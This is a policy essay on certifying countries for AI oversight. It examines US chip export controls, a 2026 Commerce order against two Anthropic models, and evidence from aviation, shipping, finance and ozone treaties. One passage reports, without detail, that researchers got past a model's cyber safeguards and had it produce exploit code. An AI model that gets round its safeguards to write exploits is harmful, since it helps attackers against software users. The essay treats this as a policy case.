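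The US government is divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Commerce Department then issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) quotes the department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

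Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, with possible exceptions for American technology companies. The rule also makes it harder for data centres anywhere to serve Chinese customers remotely. TechSpot reports that it took effect at once, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

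### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has come closest to certifying countries with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving the best American chips and models to companies and destinations that accept certain safety and security conditions. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

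| Group | Members | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country by default |
| States under a US arms embargo | China, Russia and about twenty others | Almost none |

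Middle-group countries could get more chips in two ways. A data-centre operator could get approval to build beyond the default limit if it met conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and reporting. A government could roughly double its country's allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models.

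Like certification, the rule tied a country's access to AI inputs to a published status, and it rewarded governments for changing their laws. But the US government made all the decisions, without an independent audit, based on a country's relations with the United States and its protections against theft and diversion. No country had to show that its regulator could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and several of the close allies had no such regulator. The rule also set no test that middle-group countries could pass to join the allies, and it offered embargoed countries no better status to work toward.

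The default limit was not very tight either. A country that put all 50,000 chips in one data centre could have reached 10²⁶ operations in just over three weeks. The rule would have kept most of the industry in allied countries, but it could not have stopped a country in the middle group from carrying out one dangerous training run.

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply, BIS said it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So nobody found out whether governments would tighten their laws to get more chips, which would have been useful evidence about certification.

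Dropping the rule also left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that the parent-company rule was still in force.

Since then, access has depended more openly on politics. A headline in *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Washington relaxed chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. Such support doesn't show how well a government oversees AI.

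### The June 2026 order against two models

Until 2026, American export controls on AI mostly concerned chips. On 9 June that year, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

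On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not single out foreign users, so it shut down both models worldwide that day.

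Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Yet the order treated Canadians and Japanese the same as Russians. It also let Americans use the models, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

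Pressure to lift the order grew quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Four days later, Representative Sam Liccardo questioned this new use of export controls in his office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

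The order probably didn't keep much from a foreign army. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could check it. Rasser points out that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated the original claims against Fable 5.

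He also notes the ill feeling between the two sides. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global (2026) reported that he admitted it had not gone through an interagency review. He added that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

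The order shows how fast an export control can work. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a shutdown on the day of the letter would have been far better than a year-long action plan. But the letter set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its licence, and allied governments had no say in a decision that cut off their citizens.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

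The order also rested on a disputed reading of the law. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

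The department's past practice supports this view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

The department's best argument is probably that remote access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much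 easier, but it seems a better guide to the existing rules than the department's reading.

Congress could settle the matter. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a sponsor of the Senate version, said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address such access. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared. The November rule on rented chips avoids part of the problem by requiring a licence when the supplier ships the chip, which is plainly an export. That approach does not work for a developer that serves a model from American soil, because the developer ships nothing.

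### The San Francisco Declaration

Allied governments have begun to coordinate loosely on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026, members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists nine, without Singapore.

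Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, from chipmaking inputs to ports and energy networks. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of the national rules that protect these assets and propose five working groups. The declaration does not name China, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it leaves implementation open. It is therefore a statement of intent and falls well short of a control regime with a shared list and a no-undercut rule.

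Two of the five governments in Belfield's plan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, are not among the ten. Their absence matters because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reports that the American official in charge expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign soon.

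The list of signatories also shows that alignment is an unstable test. Five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group less than two years earlier. One day after Singapore signed, it was among the five countries in the new American rule on rented chips.

In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

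### Have the controls worked?

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. Some of that gap reflects larger American investment. Customs records presumably miss smuggled chips and count a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian even when a Chinese company rents it.

Smuggling is hard to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The middle of that range, about 140,000, would be enough for several large data centres.

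Renting chips may matter just as much, and it was largely legal. TechSpot describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* concludes that existing controls do not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud. Users need only the computation, which they can get remotely, so the best argument for controlling chips, that they are physical objects, is weaker than it seems.

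James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived in August 2026. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls probably helped by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy Nvidia's best products. Domestic chip production would also weaken the IAIO's threat to cut off chips, since a state that makes its own has less to lose.

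The gap between the United States and China is much narrower in models than in computing power. Scher and colleagues put the gap in models at about six months in 2025. According to InternetUA, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence see the two countries approaching parity and think China could lead in large language models by 2030, though they expect the United States to keep its lead in the most powerful foundation models.

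Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that China might have caught up already without them. The evidence can't settle this, because no one can observe how China would have done without controls. It does suggest that controls limit the number of experiments a country can run and users it can serve more than the quality of its best model. A lead of a few months could still be valuable if the leader used it to make its systems safer, but export controls don't require that.

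### Rivals that cannot qualify

The main difference from certification is that a country excluded for its geopolitical alignment cannot gain access by regulating AI better. The parent-company rule would apply to a Chinese developer even if it adopted the strictest possible safety procedures. The conditions for H200 licences concern a particular sale, not the developer's own safety practices. China's government therefore has no trade-related reason to regulate AI more carefully, and a strong reason to replace American suppliers. Certification would at least set out what China had to do to gain access.

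Advocates of controls answer that some rivals should not qualify. A government could license its developers, pass every IAIO audit and then give the same chips to its army, whose projects the IAIO would have no right to inspect. An audit of civilian regulation can't show how that government would use its power in a war. This argument seems right for large shipments of advanced chips, and Trager and colleagues accept much of it when they say that a certificate alone would not make a country eligible to buy chips.

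The reply is weaker for finished products. A certified rival country could sell its civilian models abroad without receiving any chips, and that might give it enough reason to regulate better. Allies could keep security controls on chips and use certification for trade in models.

It hardly applies to countries that are neither rivals nor close allies. The United States worries about Malaysia because Chinese companies rent chips there, which a competent Malaysian regulator could prevent. The United States could publish the checks it wants on data-centre customers and exempt any country that carries them out. Malaysia could then qualify for the exemption by proving that its regulator works, and an IAIO auditor would ask for much the same proof.

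## Do audits of countries improve safety? Evidence from aviation, shipping and finance

Auditing how Malaysia checks its data-centre customers would achieve little if audits did not make regulators do their job better. Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three organizations that already audit states: ICAO in aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in shipping and the FATF in finance. There is good evidence that such audits change countries' laws, mixed evidence that they change enforcement, and very little evidence that they reduce accidents or crime.

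| Programme | What auditors examine | Who sees the result | Who imposes a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO safety audits | A state's aviation law and regulator | The public | Other states, if they choose |
| American aviation ratings | Regulators of foreign airlines that serve the United States | The public | The US government |
| IMO audits | A state's duties towards ships and ports | Mainly other governments | No one directly, though ports detain unsafe ships |
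| FATF evaluations | Laws against money laundering, and their results | The public | Mostly banks and investors |

### ICAO's safety audits

ICAO began auditing its members in 1999 and had covered 187 of the 193 by January 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 items between 2022 and 2024. The questions concern eight elements of oversight, from aviation law to whether officials ensure that known faults are corrected. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

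Anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state supervises its aviation industry too weakly to ensure that international standards are applied effectively. The warning is about the regulator and does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the scores of 159 states between 2014 and 2024. The average rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, but some elements improved much more than others.

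| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

A government can largely set up five of the eight elements at headquarters, such as laws, staff and written guidance. Scores for these rose by 9.6 points on average. Scores for the other three (licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues), which involve dealing with airlines and airports, rose by only 3.7 points. The gap between law and practice is widest in West and Central Africa, where states averaged 83% for their aviation laws and 36% for resolving safety issues.

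ICAO also compared each state's latest audit with the one before. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO sees this as a sign that its audits help, and they may well, but a programme in which 44% of repeat audits show no improvement is not a reliable way to improve a regulator. The comparison may also overstate the programme's effect, because states can request a visit and ICAO considers their documented progress.

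None of this shows that flying became safer. An earlier ICAO report, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that audit scores correlate with accident rates. But richer countries tend to have better regulators as well as newer aircraft and better airports, so the correlation could exist even if the audits had no effect.

ICAO estimated how many fatal accidents would have occurred if safety had not improved after 1999 by applying the lowest annual accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the growing traffic. The actual number of fatal accidents fell well below this projection. However, the projection assumes that safety would otherwise have stopped improving in 1999, which is unlikely given the progress in aircraft technology. ICAO lists technology among the causes and does not attribute the whole difference to its audits.

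### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

The United States runs its own assessments and penalises countries that fail them. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, then began to assess whether foreign regulators, not individual airlines, followed international standards. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) dates the programme to 1992 and the public ratings to 1994.

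When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is competent. Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* explains that a country in Category 1 meets ICAO standards and one in Category 2 does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot put their own flight numbers on those airlines' flights to sell seats. The FAA cannot visit every country each year, and an undated Flight Safety Foundation article describes how the agency scored 53 countries for risk and chose ten to visit.

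ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it licensed airlines. Japan, South Korea and China soon restricted new flights by Thai carriers. In June ICAO published a significant safety concern, and in October the Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The new regulator re-examined each of the country's airlines with help from British advisers, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

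The audit clearly changed Thai institutions, since the government would hardly have rebuilt its regulator that year without it. The American penalty probably mattered less than the Asian restrictions, because no Thai airline was flying to the United States when the downgrade came. Mexico had far more American traffic at stake. *FAA Announces Downgrade Of Mexico's Safety Rating* (Broderick and Ranson, 2021) reported Mexico's downgrade in May 2021, and the country regained Category 1 in September 2023, also after about 28 months. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that governments repair their regulators sooner when a restriction affects flights their airlines want to operate.

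It is much harder to tell whether Thai passengers became safer. Fatal airline crashes are so rare in any one country that several years without one could be luck. An audit can also come too late. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Pakistan’s Safety Rating* describes a downgrade that followed the Karachi crash of May 2020, which killed 97 of the 99 people on board.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

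The FAA rates other countries' regulators, but its own oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Foreign regulators mostly relied on that certificate under mutual recognition agreements. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

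A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. A year later, a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest.

ICAO's audits were poorly suited to prevent this. The United States had scored well above the world average and deserved to, since the FAA had good laws, many qualified staff and detailed procedures. But the FAA applied them badly to one aircraft. An auditor sampling the FAA's files might have noticed how much work it left to Boeing, but would have needed great luck and expertise to find the fault in MCAS.

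Frontier AI is even more concentrated than aircraft manufacturing. If the IAIO certified the United States and other members stopped examining American models, one mistake by an American regulator could affect them all at once. The MAX case also shows how to limit the damage. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the aircraft to fly ten weeks after the FAA did. This is a reason to let IAIO members use the emergency power to block a model even when it comes from a certified state, and for members to keep enough experts of their own to judge when to use it.

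### Shipping: weak flags and strong ports

A ship comes under the law of the state where its owner registers it, known as the flag state. Owners can choose a state with low fees and light supervision, so shipping has long faced the kind of race to the bottom that supporters of certification fear in AI.

The IMO started auditing states in 2006, at first only those that volunteered. The audits became compulsory in 2016, and each state undergoes one about every seven years. Auditors check whether a government carries out its duties as a flag, port and coastal state. Other governments receive a summary, but the public mostly sees combined findings that don't name countries. Shipowners and insurers therefore cannot easily use the audits to avoid a badly run flag, and researchers cannot easily compare the results with shipwrecks. Good evidence that these audits reduce losses is hard to find.

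The IMO does publish a list of countries that meet its rules on training seafarers, based largely on documents that governments submit. The first list, in 2000, had 71 countries and Hong Kong, and most seafaring nations have since joined it. The Philippines was on the list from the start, yet European inspectors who visited its maritime colleges and authorities from 2006 onwards kept finding shortcomings that the documents had not revealed. The European Union threatened to stop recognizing Philippine certificates, on which about 50,000 ships' officers depended, and decided to continue only in March 2023, after government reforms. Even with so many jobs at risk, the improvements took well over a decade.

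Port inspections partly make up for neglect by flag states. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, inspectors board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. The authorities also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, based on inspections and detentions over the past three years. Ships under a poorly ranked flag get more inspections, and repeatedly unsafe ships can lose access to the region's ports.

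*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may be chance, because a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will tend to look better at the next. Owners may also repair mainly what inspectors check. Still, this is more direct evidence of safer ships than any available for audits of flag states, and it supports testing individual AI models as well as auditing countries.

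### Finance: new laws and modest results

The FATF sends teams of officials from other countries to evaluate a state. The teams give separate marks for technical compliance (whether laws and institutions meet the FATF's 40 recommendations) and effectiveness (how well the state achieves the eleven outcomes mentioned earlier). A new round of evaluations has begun, and FATF (2025) named Belgium and Malaysia as the first countries. FATF (2026) announced the adoption of reports on Canada and Türkiye in June.

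A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list and agree to an action plan, while the black list is for the most serious cases. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026. That leaves 18 countries, including Vietnam, which was warned about its slow progress. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar remain on the black list.

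The FATF asks banks to cut ties with North Korea, but it does not ask them to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries. The June edition of the list, FATF (2026), says that FATF standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Much of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks and investors, who treat the list as a warning about risk and act on it without being asked.

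In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether this pressure changes laws. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF recommends. Listed countries did so sooner, especially those that depended more on international markets. This comparison is much better evidence than a worldwide trend, because the unlisted countries show roughly what would have happened without listing. But listed countries know exactly which laws the FATF wants, and may pass them without enforcing them.

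*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), by two International Monetary Fund economists, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It used machine learning to select which other influences on investment to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. The true effect may be smaller, because countries are often listed when they have other troubles that also deter investors. Even half that fall, though, would be a much larger penalty than a warning should carry.

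The results are less impressive than the laws. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 97% of 120 countries had low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of criminal money passing through the financial system. Pressure also does little where a state lacks the means to respond. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed all their deadlines.

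The United States is an example of compliance on paper. In 2016, FATF evaluators gave it the lowest mark for failing to find out who really owns American companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in 2024 the FATF raised the mark to "largely compliant". A year later, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

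### Two figures from the 2023 proposal

Trager and colleagues argue that the success of these regimes makes a similar one for AI look feasible. They report that yearly civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though traffic grew enormously. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

The aviation figures show that flying has become far safer, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of audits. Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty in December 1944, and the audits began 55 years later. Jet engines, radar, better weather forecasts and cockpit warning systems all came in between. Accidents also did not fall steadily under ICAO, which says it created the audit programme partly because they were rising in the late 1980s and 1990s. Comparing two single years hides that rise. It also counts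 every accident equally, so the second 737 MAX crash is presumably just one of the 23 for 2019.

The FATF's figures are more relevant because they cover a period of regular evaluations, but they measure technical compliance, which is mostly about laws. A country can request a better rating soon after it passes a law, while its effectiveness ratings normally don't change until the next full evaluation. Compliance on paper can therefore rise quickly while results stay the same. The two percentages are also difficult to compare because the FATF revised its recommendations in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a note that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess.

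Almost every country also belongs to both systems, so there is no group of unaudited countries for comparison. Researchers could instead compare countries by when they were first audited. If accident rates fell faster in countries that ICAO audited early, before the others caught up, that would be evidence of an effect. The IAIO could make such a study much more convincing by choosing at random which states to audit first.

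### What would carry over to AI

The IAIO could copy several practices from existing audits. It should score laws and enforcement separately, as ICAO and the FATF do, because good laws could raise the average score of a country whose regulator never acts. It should publish the scores so that companies and investors can respond without waiting for governments. Its staff should also visit regulators and review a sample of their decisions, since the IMO learned so little about training in the Philippines from documents alone.

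The IAIO would have far fewer agreed standards to audit against than ICAO had. When ICAO's audits began, governments had spent half a century agreeing on detailed technical standards, from pilots' licences to runway lights. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. These were audits of systems, not countries, but an IAIO auditor would need similar standards to judge whether a regulator's tests are any good. Without them, the auditor could do little more than confirm that the regulator has staff and procedures, both of which the FAA had.

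Results would also be harder to measure for AI. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually establish why it happened. Even so, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), notes that its latest accident data do not exactly match earlier editions, partly because it changed its definitions. States also get their lowest ICAO scores in accident investigation, averaging 56%. Harm from AI is often hidden, as money laundering is, because victims may not know that a model was involved. The worst harms that worry supporters of certification have never happened, so a yearly count of zero could reflect either good regulation or luck.

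A partial substitute would be to test regulators directly. The IAIO could arrange for a willing company to submit a false report about its training hardware and see whether the regulator noticed. This would measure how well regulators detect violations, which isn't a direct measure of safety but is much better than counting statutes.

The existing regimes are slow, too. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the grey list 18 months after its December 2024 FATF evaluation. Thailand and Mexico each needed more than two years to satisfy their auditors. Such delays matter less in aviation than in AI because aircraft designs stay in service for decades. In 2013, ICAO moved to continuous monitoring, in which states update their information between audits. The IAIO would need something similar from the beginning.

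Governments agree more about aviation safety than about AI. Their agreement on fighting money laundering probably falls between the two, because some financial centres profit from laundering. Morse's results suggest that public lists work best on countries that need foreign markets. So an IAIO could probably get dozens of medium-sized countries to pass AI laws within a few years. It would have far less influence over the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

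## Does exclusion from trade bring countries in, and is it lawful?

Public lists seem to influence countries that need foreign markets, so losing access to those markets should influence them more. Trager and colleagues cite a large review of treaties to support this. The review is weaker evidence than they suggest, and the record of existing trade restrictions is more useful.

### Which treaties achieve their aims

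In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize the review they published with colleagues in 2022. The team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among three or more countries, found 224, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The studies measured very different things, from child labour to foreign investment, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance.

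Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect, and some may have done harm. For these subjects, the team also compared four ways of holding states to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results.

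Trager and colleagues go beyond the finding when they conclude that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. The successful treaties were about trade and finance, and many of them increased trade that companies already wanted. Their success doesn't show that trade penalties would make a treaty about something else work.

The result for enforcement is more relevant, but it depends on very few cases. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* reports that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement provisions, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Anything else unusual about those two environmental treaties could explain the difference. Eleven of the 20 trade and finance treaties also lacked enforcement provisions, so enforcement is unlikely to be the only reason that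 group did well. A Z-statistic is also a poor measure of an effect's size, because even a small effect can produce a large Z-statistic in the very large datasets that trade economists often have.

Two other results bear on the design of the IAIO. Oversight and transparency, which audits provide, made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better, perhaps because a text that many governments must accept by consensus gets weaker with each compromise. This mildly supports starting with a few founders.

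### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reviewed the treaty's trade rules in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Member countries had to stop importing the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting those CFCs to them by 1993. They later banned imports of certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed outside could still trade if it followed the same controls and supplied data to prove it.

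South Korea is the best-known example of a country that changed course. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the costs of adapting to exceed the aid on offer. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in February 1992, according to the United Nations Environment Programme.

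The OECD lists other reasons for joining, including technical help, a ten-year grace period for developing countries and public concern about the ozone layer. It adds that trade restrictions and the grace period were not enough to bring in most developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined until 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund for the extra costs of compliance. India and China had said they would join only if the money was adequate. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover the two of them. Membership then grew quickly, and each new member made it more costly for others to stay out. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties.

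Trade restrictions can also lead a country to ratify an agreement without complying with it. UNEP's *Decision XXII/17*, from 2010, noted that Kazakhstan could not trade in some ozone-depleting chemicals because it had not ratified an amendment. Kazakhstan ratified it the following June. But UNEP's *Decision XXVI/13* shows that in 2014 the parties were still dealing with Kazakhstan's failure to meet the treaty's limits, although it had been approved for about $6 million in international aid. Members did not always apply the ban either. South Korea exported 55 tonnes of one group of chemicals in 2008 and 2009 to a country that had not joined the amendment. UNEP reports that the parties took no further action after South Korea promised to stop.

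The most serious known violation came from a country that was party to the treaty. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year from 2014 to 2017 than from 2008 to 2012, although production had been banned worldwide since 2010. The scientists who traced the gas wrote in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that their results strongly suggested a violation. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found that emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

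The restrictions on non-parties were no use here because China was a party. Scientists detected the violation because CFC-11 escapes into the air and monitoring stations in Japan and South Korea could measure it. Neighbouring countries could not measure a secret training run as easily, so the IAIO would need good evidence from inside its member states.

### Goods made with a banned chemical

South Korea's electronics industry was probably most worried about a ban on imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but the finished goods contained little or none. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to decide whether they could also ban such imports, but no such ban took effect. Trager and colleagues' widest import ban, on products developed with uncertified AI, raises the same difficulty, because the products may not contain the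 AI used to develop them.

In July 1993, an expert panel reported in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) that laboratories could find traces of the banned chemicals in a limited range of products, though some tests would destroy the product. No one had agreed on a testing method or on how much residue would prove that a product was "made with" one of them. CFCs used as cleaning solvents would leave little or no residue. Inspectors could visit factories, but only if the exporters and their governments cooperated.

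Customs officers would also have struggled to choose what to test, because almost any traded product might include a component made with a controlled chemical, and no product code could identify the suspicious ones.

The panel had reasons for caution unrelated to detection. The ban could not have taken effect before late 1996, when developed countries would already have phased out CFCs. Almost all the main manufacturing countries had also joined by then. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, adopted later in 1993, the parties stated that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly. They therefore found the ban impractical and largely unnecessary, but did not conclude that no such ban could ever work.

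Detection would be even harder for AI, because a car part designed with a chatbot's help carries no chemical trace of that help. IAIO members would have to decide how much help counts, from a single question to a complete design, and then rely on the foreign manufacturer's own records. The IAIO would do better to leave goods designed with AI out of its trade restrictions. Restricting AI models and services themselves is much closer to restricting CFCs and refrigerators, which the parties managed to do.

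South Korea's case complicates this advice. It joined more than a year before the parties gave up on the wider ban, so the threat of that ban may have helped to persuade it, even though the ban was unenforceable. But a government deciding whether to join the IAIO could read the 1993 report and discount a similar threat.

### Diamonds, fish and personal data

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 to stop rebel groups from paying for wars with diamonds. Participating governments allow trade in rough diamonds only with one another, and every shipment needs a government certificate. In 2004 a review found that the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The other participants removed it from the scheme, and it returned in 2007 after tightening its controls. Exclusion clearly worked in this case, although the country was a very small exporter.

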